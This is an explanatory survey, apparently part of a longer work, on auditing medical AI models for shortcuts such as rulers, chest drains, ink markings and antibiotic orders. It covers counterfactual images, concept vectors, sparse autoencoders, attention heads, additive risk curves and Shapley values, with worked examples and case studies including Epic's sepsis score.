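The dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was the "malignant" one. For each pair, they judged which image looked more like melanoma and recorded what differed. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words, and the team grouped these descriptions into a list for the rest, while still allowing new entries. Starting with free descriptions avoided limiting the audit to defects the researchers already expected.

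| Difference between the two versions | Association | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Dermatologists use it the same way |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Recognised warning sign |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Possible sun damage, a risk factor, but absent from diagnostic guidelines |
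| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | Probably irrelevant, though it may hint at the body part |
| Pinker image | Varied by classifier | Lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant in photographs | Unclear: skin tone, shadow or lighting |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, so all five relied at least partly on something a dermatologist would look at. ModelDerm used it backwards on dermoscopic images, which its developers had never trained it on. Heat maps would probably have missed most of this, since the team learned little from the three kinds it tried on SIIM-ISIC except that the model might be using the lesion.

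The pink tint was the clearest defect, and the researchers could check it without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's score changed. The scores moved in the directions the dermatologists had found. For example, a pinker image lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's. The largest average change for any tint was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's score. A different lamp or phone camera could therefore push a borderline melanoma's score below the threshold.

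Most of the other findings lack such a check, because no available tool could, for example, add an irregular pigment pattern to a mole without changing anything else. The team tried to test brightness, but the results depended on which of three formulas they used. They could not establish whether the classifiers responded to dark skin itself or to dim lighting. This gap is serious because earlier research had found that skin classifiers perform worse on darker skin.

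The pairs also reveal little about how much each attribute matters. A "malignant" version may have a darker mole, more brown spots and less hair, all at once. The classifier's output shows the combined effect of these changes, and one change might matter only in combination with another. Counting how often an attribute appears doesn't solve this, because dermatologists notice some differences more easily than others. The two readers usually agreed on whether an attribute pointed towards melanoma, but not on how often it appeared.

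An attribute's absence from the list is weak evidence that a classifier ignores it. These generators are poor at making large changes of shape, so they may rarely alter a mole's size even if the classifier relies on it. They also learn little about things that seldom appear in the images, such as stitches.

This kind of audit needs medical experts to identify the medically meaningful features in the generated images (Traynis, 2023, *Explaining counterfactual images*). Each dermatologist needed about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, or 24 hours for all 960. For a single product, the same number of originals would take each of them about five hours, plus time to screen out flawed images. Training one generator took a week to a month on one graphics card. This much work rules out a quick check by a busy hospital but is modest for a company preparing to sell a medical device.

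### Attri-Net: a classifier built on its own counterfactuals

In these audits, the counterfactual images are post hoc explanations, so a generator can misrepresent the classifier. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, avoid this separation by making the counterfactual part of the classifier. Their model, Attri-Net, detects several diseases in chest X-rays. For each disease, a generator M produces a map of the pixel changes that would remove the signs of that disease from the X-ray x:

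x̂ = x + M(x)

The result x̂ should look like an X-ray of a patient without the disease. If the patient has an enlarged heart, the map should contain large changes around the heart's outline. If the heart is normal, the map should be almost blank. The model then makes its decision from the map alone:

p = σ(Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ × Sᵢⱼ)

Sᵢⱼ is the average change in a block of 32 × 32 pixels, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that the model has learned for that block. The function σ converts the sum into a probability. An X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels gives 100 blocks. If the map darkens a block by 0.2 on average and the block's weight is −5, the block adds 1 to the sum. Anyone can calculate a block's exact contribution by multiplying its average change by its weight.

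The training objective rewards correct classification and realistic disease-free images. It also penalises the total size of the changes, with double weight on patients who don't have the disease. Unlike L_keep, this penalty applies directly to the difference from the original. A fourth term pulls the maps for each disease towards two averages, one for patients with the disease and one for those without. Together with the weights, these averages provide a global explanation of which image features the model uses. In *Attri-Net*, an extended version of the work, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) report that this global explanation exposed a text label they had planted in the training images.

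The readable design reduced accuracy little, if at all, in this test. Attri-Net's AUC was 0.873 on CheXpert, compared with 0.875 for a standard ResNet-50. It was 0.779 against 0.778 on the NIH images and 0.789 against 0.764 on VinDr-CXR, a smaller collection. However, another interpretable model reached 0.836 on VinDr-CXR, and the best entry in the CheXpert competition had scored 0.930.

Most of the change highlighted in the maps fell outside the areas that experts had marked as diseased. On average, only 21% fell inside them on CheXpert, 16% on the NIH images and 7.5% on VinDr-CXR. Some of the rest may be real effects of the disease outside the marked area, but the model may also use irrelevant cues. The researchers therefore added a training term that penalises changes outside the regions where each disease usually appears. This roughly doubled all three percentages, but the AUC on CheXpert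 fell to 0.848. The model trained without this term may have owed some of its accuracy to features unrelated to the disease.

Attri-Net's last step is fully readable, but the map it uses comes from a deep network whose workings nobody can read. In the 2023 paper, Sun and colleagues trained the model for correct classification alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.934 on VinDr-CXR. They then compared its maps for four X-rays, only one of which showed the disease. That X-ray received 25% of the highlighted change, the share expected if the maps did not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. The maps contained enough information for accurate decisions, but not in a form that a person could use. Training with the full set of terms raised the share to 55%. Even so, the objective does not prevent the generator from detecting a hospital tag and recording it as a slight change over the heart.

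## Can auditors find shortcuts by looking inside an image model?

An image model processes an X-ray in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations, and the last layer produces the score. Some patterns of activations correspond to things a person could name, such as a rib or a tube. An auditor who can read these patterns can check whether a pneumothorax detector has one for chest drains and, if so, whether its score depends on that pattern.

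The second check matters because a model can register information without using it, as with patients' sex in the OSCAR experiment.

### Testing a named concept

A concept is a human-nameable property, such as "chest drain", that an auditor looks for in a model's internal activity. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe the standard way to do this, which dates from 2018. It represents the concept as a direction among the activations, called a concept activation vector:

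1. Collect some images that show a drain and some that don't.
2. Run them all through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear boundary that separates the two sets of activations.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the drain images.

The auditor then measures whether the score rises when the activations move along this direction. For an image x, the sensitivity is

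S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) stands for the activations, v is the concept vector, and ∇f is the rate at which the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors) summarises the result over all the images that contain the concept:

TCAV = (concept images with S(x) > 0) / (all concept images)

This hypothetical example uses a layer with two activations, although real layers have hundreds or thousands. Suppose the drain direction is v = (0.8, 0.6) and the auditor has five X-rays with drains.

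| X-ray | Gradient of the score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.34 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.10 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.08 |
| 5 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.14 |

The sensitivity of the first X-ray is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.34. Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Pahde and colleagues interpret 0.5 as no reliance on the concept, and values near 1 or 0 as a sign that the concept consistently raises or lowers the model's output. The score doesn't measure the size of the effect. A model that responds very weakly to drains, but always positively, scores 1.

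The concept vector can also point the wrong way. Suppose the first activation measures drain plus brightness and the second measures brightness alone. The best way to detect a drain is to subtract the second from the first, so the linear boundary gives the direction (1, −1). A model that ignores the first activation and gives higher scores to darker images doesn't use drains, but its sensitivity along (1, −1) is positive for every image. Its TCAV score is therefore 1, which wrongly suggests that it relies on drains.

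Pahde and colleagues describe an alternative, the pattern-CAV, which follows how the activations vary with the concept. When both sets have the same number of images, it is the average activation for images with a drain minus the average for images without one. If both sets are equally bright, the pattern-CAV is (1, 0), and the sensitivity is correctly zero. The original CAV is still better at detecting whether an image contains the concept.

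The result also depends on which layer the auditor examines. In one network trained on chest X-rays, Pahde and colleagues used concept vectors to identify patients with pacemakers. The AUC was 0.70 at the fourth convolutional layer and 0.98 at the tenth. An auditor who had tried only the early layer might have concluded that the model encoded little information about pacemakers.

### Sorting explanations to find an unnamed cue

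Auditors can use TCAV only to test for a shortcut they already suspect. To find candidates, they can use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heat map for every image of one class, such as melanoma, measures how much each pair of maps differs, and groups similar maps. If most maps highlight the mole but a small group highlights the edge of the picture, an auditor can inspect the images in that group and may find that each contains a ruler.

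Grouping images by their heat maps works only if the cue appears in roughly the same place each time. In the skin images that Pahde and colleagues studied, rulers lay at all angles and positions, so the heat maps of these images were scattered across the whole plot. They therefore also grouped the images by how much each internal channel contributed to the score, wherever in the picture it responded. The ruler images then formed a clear group.

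A small, unusual group of cases may reflect a rare but valid medical sign rather than a shortcut, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge it. A shortcut is harder to notice if the model uses it for half of its cases, because those cases don't look unusual.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under difficult but realistic conditions, with little data and a false cue that almost always accompanied the label. They used its groups in place of hand-made labels marking which images contained the cue. SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images broke the pattern. This matters in practice because four of the five repair methods they compared need such labels.

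### Reveal to Revise

Reveal to Revise combines these tools into a four-step cycle:

1. Reveal: find suspicious groups of images or internal channels, for example with SpRAy.
2. Model: represent the cue, usually as a concept vector, and use it to find more images that contain it.
3. Revise: alter or retrain the model so that it stops using the cue.
4. Re-evaluate: test the revised model on images with and without the cue.

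The second step can also correct the auditor's labels. The software ranks all images by how far their activations extend along the concept vector, and a person checks the highest-ranked images that have no label for the cue. Pahde and colleagues used these rankings to find rulers and pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

The researchers applied the full cycle to skin and endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). To create a known defect in each dataset, they added a cue to some training cases of a single class. They then added the same cue to every test case. For one type of network, the table gives the false positive rate, which is the share of patients without the condition whom the model flagged as having it.

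| Data and affected class | Planted cue | Share of the class with the cue | False positives, no cue | False positives, cue in every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, melanoma | Black circle, as from a microscope | 20% | 2% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, disease | Timestamp | 10% | 2% | 48% |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | Extra brightness | 10% | 9% | 73% |
| ECGs, thickened heart muscle | Static noise in one second of one lead | 50% | 0% | 43% |

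Planting the cue in a tenth of the examples in one class was enough to create a strong shortcut. When every recording contained the noise, the ECG model's overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but it wrongly flagged 43% of the patients without thickened heart muscle.

The researchers found all four planted cues, but no single technique found them all. SpRAy isolated the brightened X-rays, whereas sorting the model's internal channels did not reveal them. In the ECGs, SpRAy missed the noisy recordings because they formed a group too large to stand out, but sorting the channels revealed a few that responded to the noise. Another method, which sorts a model's decisions into typical strategies, showed one strategy covering exactly half of the test cases, the same share that had received the noise.

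The researchers also found cues that nobody had planted. The skin models associated rulers with melanoma and sticking plasters with harmless moles, an X-ray model had channels that responded to pacemakers, and an endoscopy model used the insertion tube as a sign of health. These findings are less certain, because the researchers added only the planted cues to test images. They also knew from earlier work that these collections contained rulers, plasters and pacemakers, so the results are weak evidence of how an auditor would fare with an unfamiliar dataset.

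Attempts to repair the models worked to varying degrees. One method removes the cue's direction from the activations, but only for images that seem to contain the cue. On test images with the planted cue, it raised the original models' accuracy from 28% to 60% for skin, from 60% to 92% for endoscopy and from 42% to 76% for X-rays. Retraining with a penalty for sensitivity to the cue worked even better with this type of network.

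### Letting a word list supply the concepts

Another approach is to test so many concepts that the auditor doesn't have to guess the right one. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 20,000 most common English words and adds medical terms. It tests models that take images and text and answer in words.

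A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well each word fits each image. The software then fits a concept vector for each word and averages the audited model's sensitivity along it. Unlike TCAV, this method takes the size of the effect into account. The software repeats the calculation on resampled sets of images and keeps only words that pass a significance test. With 20,000 words, the threshold is 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025.

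The researchers tested the method on simple drawn shapes, for which they could measure what each model really used. For 60 models, they reversed the relation between a false cue and the label after training. The method correctly identified the direction of the cue's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a simpler approach that only correlates the words with the model's answers. A hospital that audits a model with its own X-rays faces the same problem, because a marker may occur together with pneumonia in those images without the model using it. The method failed on position, such as left versus right, where heat maps work well.

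In one model that estimated whether skin lesions were malignant, the words that raised the estimate included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are small bleeds under the skin. The images that best matched these words showed the blue and purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Someone who read only the list of words could have taken "purpura" as a sign of sound medical reasoning.

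To confirm the finding, the researchers drew purple dots on artificially generated pictures of skin. The dots raised the estimate for darker skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but for lighter skin only when it contained none, as expected from the word rankings. In a second model, words such as "neck" and "hair" lowered the estimate. Generated pictures with a face or scalp as the background also got lower estimates than plain skin, so such a model could miss cancers on the head.

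In chest X-rays, "wiring" was one of the top words for telling normal from abnormal images. The word matched pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which suggests that the model was detecting signs of treatment and monitoring. The paper reports no tests on edited X-rays to confirm this.

### Sparse autoencoders and a language model as auditor

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps both a drain and the edge of a rib. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, so the concepts have to share. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second, small network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, almost all of them zero for any given image, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

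z ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here z stands for the original activations, b is a constant, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while allowing only a few features to be active at once. The hope is that each feature then stands for one thing, which a person can identify by looking at the images where it is strongest. (Researchers apply the same technique to models that read clinical text.)

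The list is too long for a radiologist to read through. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to read it instead. They built a pneumothorax detector from a chest X-ray network with 768 activations and trained it on 1,152 patients. Half had both a pneumothorax and a drain and half had neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time, and they kept the 120 that best separated the two groups.

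For each feature, the team gave the language model the five X-rays that produced the strongest response, with the responding areas highlighted. The model returned a short description and a score from 0 to 10. The team tried two sets of instructions. In one set, they told the model that every pneumothorax patient in the data had a drain and asked whether the feature marked a tube or line. In the other, they asked more generally whether it marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax. These instructions didn't mention drains but listed medical devices among the examples.

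With a cut-off of 8, the tube instructions selected 24 features and the general instructions selected 38, with 18 features in both sets. The general set also included features for ECG leads, printed text and image borders. The team used each set to sort X-rays by how strongly the suspect features responded. They then derived up to eight directions from the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring images, and retrained the detector with a penalty for relying on those directions.

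The team measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain, each present or absent. The original detector reached 33.3%. A detector trained on data balanced for drains reached 56.0%, and several of the retrained detectors matched or exceeded that. The derived directions also covered nearly all of the direction computed from actual drain labels, so the language model had identified the drain.

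The language model never saw the drain labels, but the experiment still depended on them. The 600 X-rays that the team sorted were balanced by drain status, and the team chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which also requires the labels. The labels came from software. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient shifts a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The repaired detectors were still unfit for use, since 56% is barely better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

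The researchers report no error rate for the language model's scores. Six of the 24 tube features scored below the cut-off under the general instructions, so the model either underrated them with those instructions or mislabelled them with the tube instructions. A radiologist would have to review all 120 features to settle this. The improvement after retraining also does not show which of the selected features the detector had relied on, because the penalty covered several directions at once.

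### Signals that a model may not use

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains on a layer's activations to see what information they contain. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes to successive stages of MedCLIP's image network. They trained the probes to detect disease rather than drains, and measured each probe's confidence. Earlier experiments with artificial cues had suggested that a network detects a small object, such as a drain, in its late stages and a diffuse pattern, such as scanner noise, in its early ones.

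On the NIH X-rays, confidence stayed low for the first 13 stages and then rose sharply for patients with pneumothorax, with or without a drain. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was somewhat higher for those labelled as having a drain. This fits a network that uses drains as a shortcut in its late stages, but a network might also recognise a collapsed lung late because it is a localised finding. The comparison also depends on the questionable drain labels described earlier.

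On X-rays from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner, the probes' predictions for pneumothorax became confident by the third stage, which would be consistent with a shortcut based on scanner noise. But only four of the test patients with pneumothorax were imaged on one of the scanners, and that scanner's images also had an "R" in the corner. The team didn't alter any images or activations, so the study suggests where to look for a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one.

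When a probe fails to detect a feature, that is also weak evidence that the information is absent. In an experiment on photographs of birds, Fel and colleagues erased information about the background from a middle layer, so that linear probes did little better than chance. A more flexible probe still detected the background with an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect it again two layers later.

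In vision transformers, auditors can also examine the attention heads, the parts that relate the image patches to one another. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the patches, which sets how much information it takes from each. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) examined all 144 heads of one such model on 200 chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients. One head stood out, putting 34.6% of its weight on a single corner patch of an X-ray with lettering in the corner. An even spread over the 196 patches would give each patch 0.5%. In 123 of the 200 images, the same head gave the top left corner more than twice as much weight per patch as the centre of the chest.

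The researchers painted over the lettering with matching texture to find out whether it caused this. In the 123 affected images, the head's attention to the lungs rose by 52% on average, while in the other 77 it hardly changed. This is good evidence that the corner lettering draws the head's attention.

The head's response to the marking doesn't show that the diagnosis depends on it. The model had learned from everyday photographs, so the head probably responds to any small patch of high contrast. Switching off the same head in a version trained to diagnose chest X-rays changed the diagnosis in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others. Switching off two more suspect heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%.

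Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same signal and that ordinary testing misses the danger. They may be right, but a classifier that ignores the lettering would give the same result. Painting over the lettering and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a more direct test, but they report only the change in attention.

### Confirming a finding, and who can do it

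An auditor can intervene on a suspected cue in the image or in the activations. Editing the image tests the whole model and needs no access to its internals, but a convincing edit is much harder for a chest drain than for a purple dot. In the activations, the software can remove the concept directly:

a′ = a − λv

The amount λ is usually the difference between the image's value along the concept direction and the average for images without the concept. If X-rays without drains average 1 along the drain direction and this X-ray measures 4, the software subtracts 3. A large fall in the pneumothorax score then suggests that the model relied on the drain.

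The fall could also occur because the drain direction overlaps with the signal for the collapsed lung, so that subtracting it removes part of both. Pahde and colleagues saw this kind of damage in one X-ray network, where removing the brightness direction sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary images. A sensible control is to subtract random directions of the same size, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches to check the effect of laterality markers.

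| Method | What the auditor needs | Must the auditor name the cue first? | Suitable confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Activations, gradients, example images of the concept | Yes | Add the cue to images or remove its direction |
| SpRAy | Many images of one class and a heat map for each; internals for the stronger version | No, but a person must interpret the groups | Paste the cue onto images without it |
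| Visual concept ranking | Activations, gradients, unlabelled images, a captioning-type model | No, but a word must fit the cue | Edit or generate images |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations for many images, computing time | No, but someone must label the features | Suppress one feature and compare the scores |
| Probe | Activations and labels for whatever the probe predicts | Usually | Remove the signal and compare the scores |
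| Attention-head analysis | Attention weights and the ability to switch off heads | The auditor must know where to look | Paint over the cue and compare the diagnoses |

A developer has all of this, while a hospital that receives only a score for each X-ray can do little more than edit images. Researchers have the same problem. Earlier work had found that giving ChatGPT worked examples improved its skin-cancer predictions for patients with darker skin and worsened them for those with lighter skin. Janizek and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT's gradients, so they studied an open model with the same pattern. Their finding about ink markings may therefore not apply to ChatGPT.

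## How are risk scores built on patient records checked?

Each input in a patient record, such as age or the presence of a chest drain, has its own column. An auditor can therefore read the list of inputs before running the model, then change an age from 60 to 70, leave the rest of the record as it was, and see how the score changes. With an image model, the auditor has to work out which pixels or activations represent the drain, and may need an image generator to change it.

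The column names can still mislead. A column called "heart rate" may contain zeros for patients whose pulse nobody recorded, and a column for antibiotics reflects a doctor's suspicion of infection as well as the drug given.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s study in which researchers from several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method, which learned readable if-then rules, produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

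The rule that asthma predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia was true of the data, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. Using the rule to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous, because these patients' low risk depended on the care that a low score might have denied them.

The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have fixed this by removing the asthma column or retraining without asthma patients, but they dropped the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and therefore looked safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by setting the asthma weight to zero or making it positive.

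The problem extends beyond pneumonia. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually build prediction models on data that include patients who already received the treatment in question.

### Reading and editing a score curve by curve

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results:

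log odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the probability of death, ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log odds, and β₀ is the baseline. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The researchers also added ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, each readable as a small heat map.

Anyone can calculate a prediction by adding values from the curves. The baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If the patient's other features add nothing, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk. For a patient under 50 with the same fever, age contributes −0.27 instead, and the risk is 19%.

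Several curves looked odd to someone with medical knowledge.

| Input | What the curve showed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lower risk | Intensive care |
| Chronic lung disease; history of chest pain | Lower risk | Perhaps earlier and more aggressive care |
| Age | Jumps at 67 and 86, drop above 100 | Possibly retirement at 67; unclear at 86; very few patients above 100 |
| Blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test | Lower risk at a value of 0 | Zero means "not measured", and doctors skip the test in patients who seem healthy |
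| Heart rate | No difference between 40 and 120 | No patient had a recorded value in that range |

The curves for lung disease and chest pain justify the earlier team's caution, since nobody in the 1990s had noticed those patterns. The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the data. Staff had entered 0 for 91% of patients, apparently because they treated every pulse between 40 and 120 as normal. A hospital that entered a real reading of 80 would be giving the model a value that was not in its training data.

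The curves are also easy to edit. Each one averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the overall level of risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician used purpose-built software to remove the effect of asthma from the same pneumonia model and replace the sudden rise in risk between ages 81 and 87 with a straight line.

Deleting the asthma curve makes the model safer, but the model then gives patients with asthma an average risk, when their risk without intensive care is probably higher. There is no way to estimate from the data how much higher. The model's inputs for wheezing and chronic lung disease may also carry some of the same pattern. Removing the asthma column and retraining could make this worse, because the curves for correlated inputs would change to make up for the missing one.

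### Shapley values by hand

Many newer scores have no curves to read. Some are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. For these, auditors usually turn to SHAP, which *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes as by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical literature. SHAP divides one patient's score among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players:

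φᵢ = (1/M!) × Σ_R [v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R)]

M is the number of inputs, and R is an order in which they become known. S_R is the set of inputs known before input i in that order, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The Shapley value φᵢ is therefore the change in the expected score when input i becomes known, averaged over every possible order.

Take a made-up sepsis score, in percentage points, with two yes-or-no inputs:

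score = 2 + 10 × antibiotics + 4 × fever

Half of patients have a fever, half are on antibiotics, and for now the two are unrelated. The average score is 2 + 5 + 2 = 9. A patient who has a fever and is on antibiotics scores 16, so there are 7 points to explain. If we know only that the patient is on antibiotics, the expected score is 2 + 10 + 2 = 14. If we know only that the patient has a fever, it is 2 + 5 + 4 = 11.

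| Order | Antibiotics | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics first | 14 − 9 = 5 | 16 − 14 = 2 |
| Fever first | 16 − 11 = 5 | 11 − 9 = 2 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 2 |

The order of the inputs makes no difference here. For any linear score with unrelated inputs, an input's Shapley value is its weight times its distance from its average, which here is 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5. Ten inputs have 3.6 million possible orders, so the software samples them or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

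### When the inputs are correlated

In a real hospital, fever and antibiotics go together. Suppose that 90% of patients with a fever are on antibiotics, compared with 10% of the others. If we know only that a patient is on antibiotics, a fever is likely, so the expected score is 2 + 10 + 4 × 0.9 = 15.6. If we know only that the patient has a fever, the expected score is 2 + 9 + 4 = 15.

| Order | Antibiotics | Fever |
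|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics first | 15.6 − 9 = 6.6 | 16 − 15.6 = 0.4 |
| Fever first | 16 − 15 = 1 | 15 − 9 = 6 |
| Shapley value | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The formula for the score hasn't changed, but conditional Shapley values now make fever look almost as important as antibiotics because they account for the correlation between the two inputs. Interventional Shapley values ignore that correlation and still give 5 and 2.

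Conditional values can even raise a false alarm by giving credit to an input the model doesn't use. If the score were 2 + 10 × fever, with antibiotics left out of the formula, the same calculation would still give antibiotics 2 of the 5 points to explain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in American health survey data. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional method gave credit to body mass index, although the model didn't use it.

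Interventional values have a different weakness. They are calculated as if patients on antibiotics were equally likely to have a fever or not, which gives a lot of weight to patients who are on antibiotics but have no fever. This is harmless in a linear score, but a complex model may behave unpredictably for combinations that were rare or absent in training, and those outputs enter the average.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether the user wants to understand the model or the data. Auditors usually want to understand the model, which favours interventional values. In Chen and colleagues' test on loan applications, resetting the inputs with the highest interventional values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than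 resetting those with the highest conditional values. Conditional values are more useful for finding inputs that stand in for a removed one, such as columns that still reveal patients' race after a developer has removed it.

Neither version shows what would happen to a patient whose treatment changed. In the made-up score, withholding antibiotics from an infected patient would lower the score but could kill the patient. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated customer data in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's documentation. Reporting a software bug had no effect on renewal, but customers who reported more bugs got higher predicted renewal rates because heavy users reported more bugs and were also more likely to renew.

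A negative value is just as ambiguous. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a carbohydrate-rich breakfast lowers the prediction but doesn't protect against the condition. Breakfast and the condition both affect the same measurement, so an abnormal result may be harmless if the patient has eaten. Asthma in the pneumonia data would also get a negative value, but for a different reason, and only someone who knows how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma could distinguish the two cases.

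### What attribution could have found in Epic's sepsis score

The first version of Epic's sepsis score, which performed poorly at other hospitals, had at least two faults. It used antibiotics as an input, and its developer chose a questionable label.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the score added to what doctors already knew. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

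| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The score was no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. Part of the drop occurred because the record contains little early in a stay. A comparison model that used no doctors' orders fell less, from 0.60 to 0.51. Kamran and colleagues suggest that the antibiotics input contributed to the score's larger drop, but they didn't test the score without it.

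Attribution could have exposed this fault. Anyone with the score's weights and the average inputs could have calculated how many points antibiotics added for each patient, and even the list of inputs would have been reason to check for it. But the timing test was needed to show how little warning the score gave.

According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had labelled patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset to when a doctor intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who tested the score, objected that billing practices vary between hospitals and that doctors miss some cases. A model trained on these labels learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and antibiotics are a useful input for that prediction.

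Shapley values could not have revealed the label problem, because they are calculated from only the finished model and its inputs, without the label. The same applies to the score that used medical spending as a stand-in for medical need, where attribution would have shown sensible-looking predictors of cost. A surprisingly large value for antibiotics might have prompted someone to ask how Epic defined sepsis, but answering that takes the developer's documentation or a test against a better label. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports such a test, in which the score missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

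Epic replied, in a statement published by TechTarget, that the researchers had not fine-tuned the score as hospitals need to do before using it. MetroHealth, a hospital system, ran a trial in an emergency department and reported that patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings. A score may therefore help doctors act faster even when it partly reflects what they already suspect.

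Epic's 2022 revision addressed both faults. According to company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the revised algorithm relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset.

### Should high-stakes scores be readable by design?

Supporters of inherently interpretable models argue that a readable score avoids the problems of SHAP because the score's curves can't misrepresent the model and a doctor can repair a bad curve directly. Critics usually object that readable models are less accurate.

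Caruana and colleagues found that their additive model was about as accurate as more complex models. On the pneumonia data, it had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.849 for a boosting method. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and nearly 200,000 training patients. On this task, the additive model scored 0.783 and boosting 0.784. Plain logistic regression did worse on both tasks, at 0.843 and 0.752, which suggests that the additive model's flexible curves improved its accuracy.

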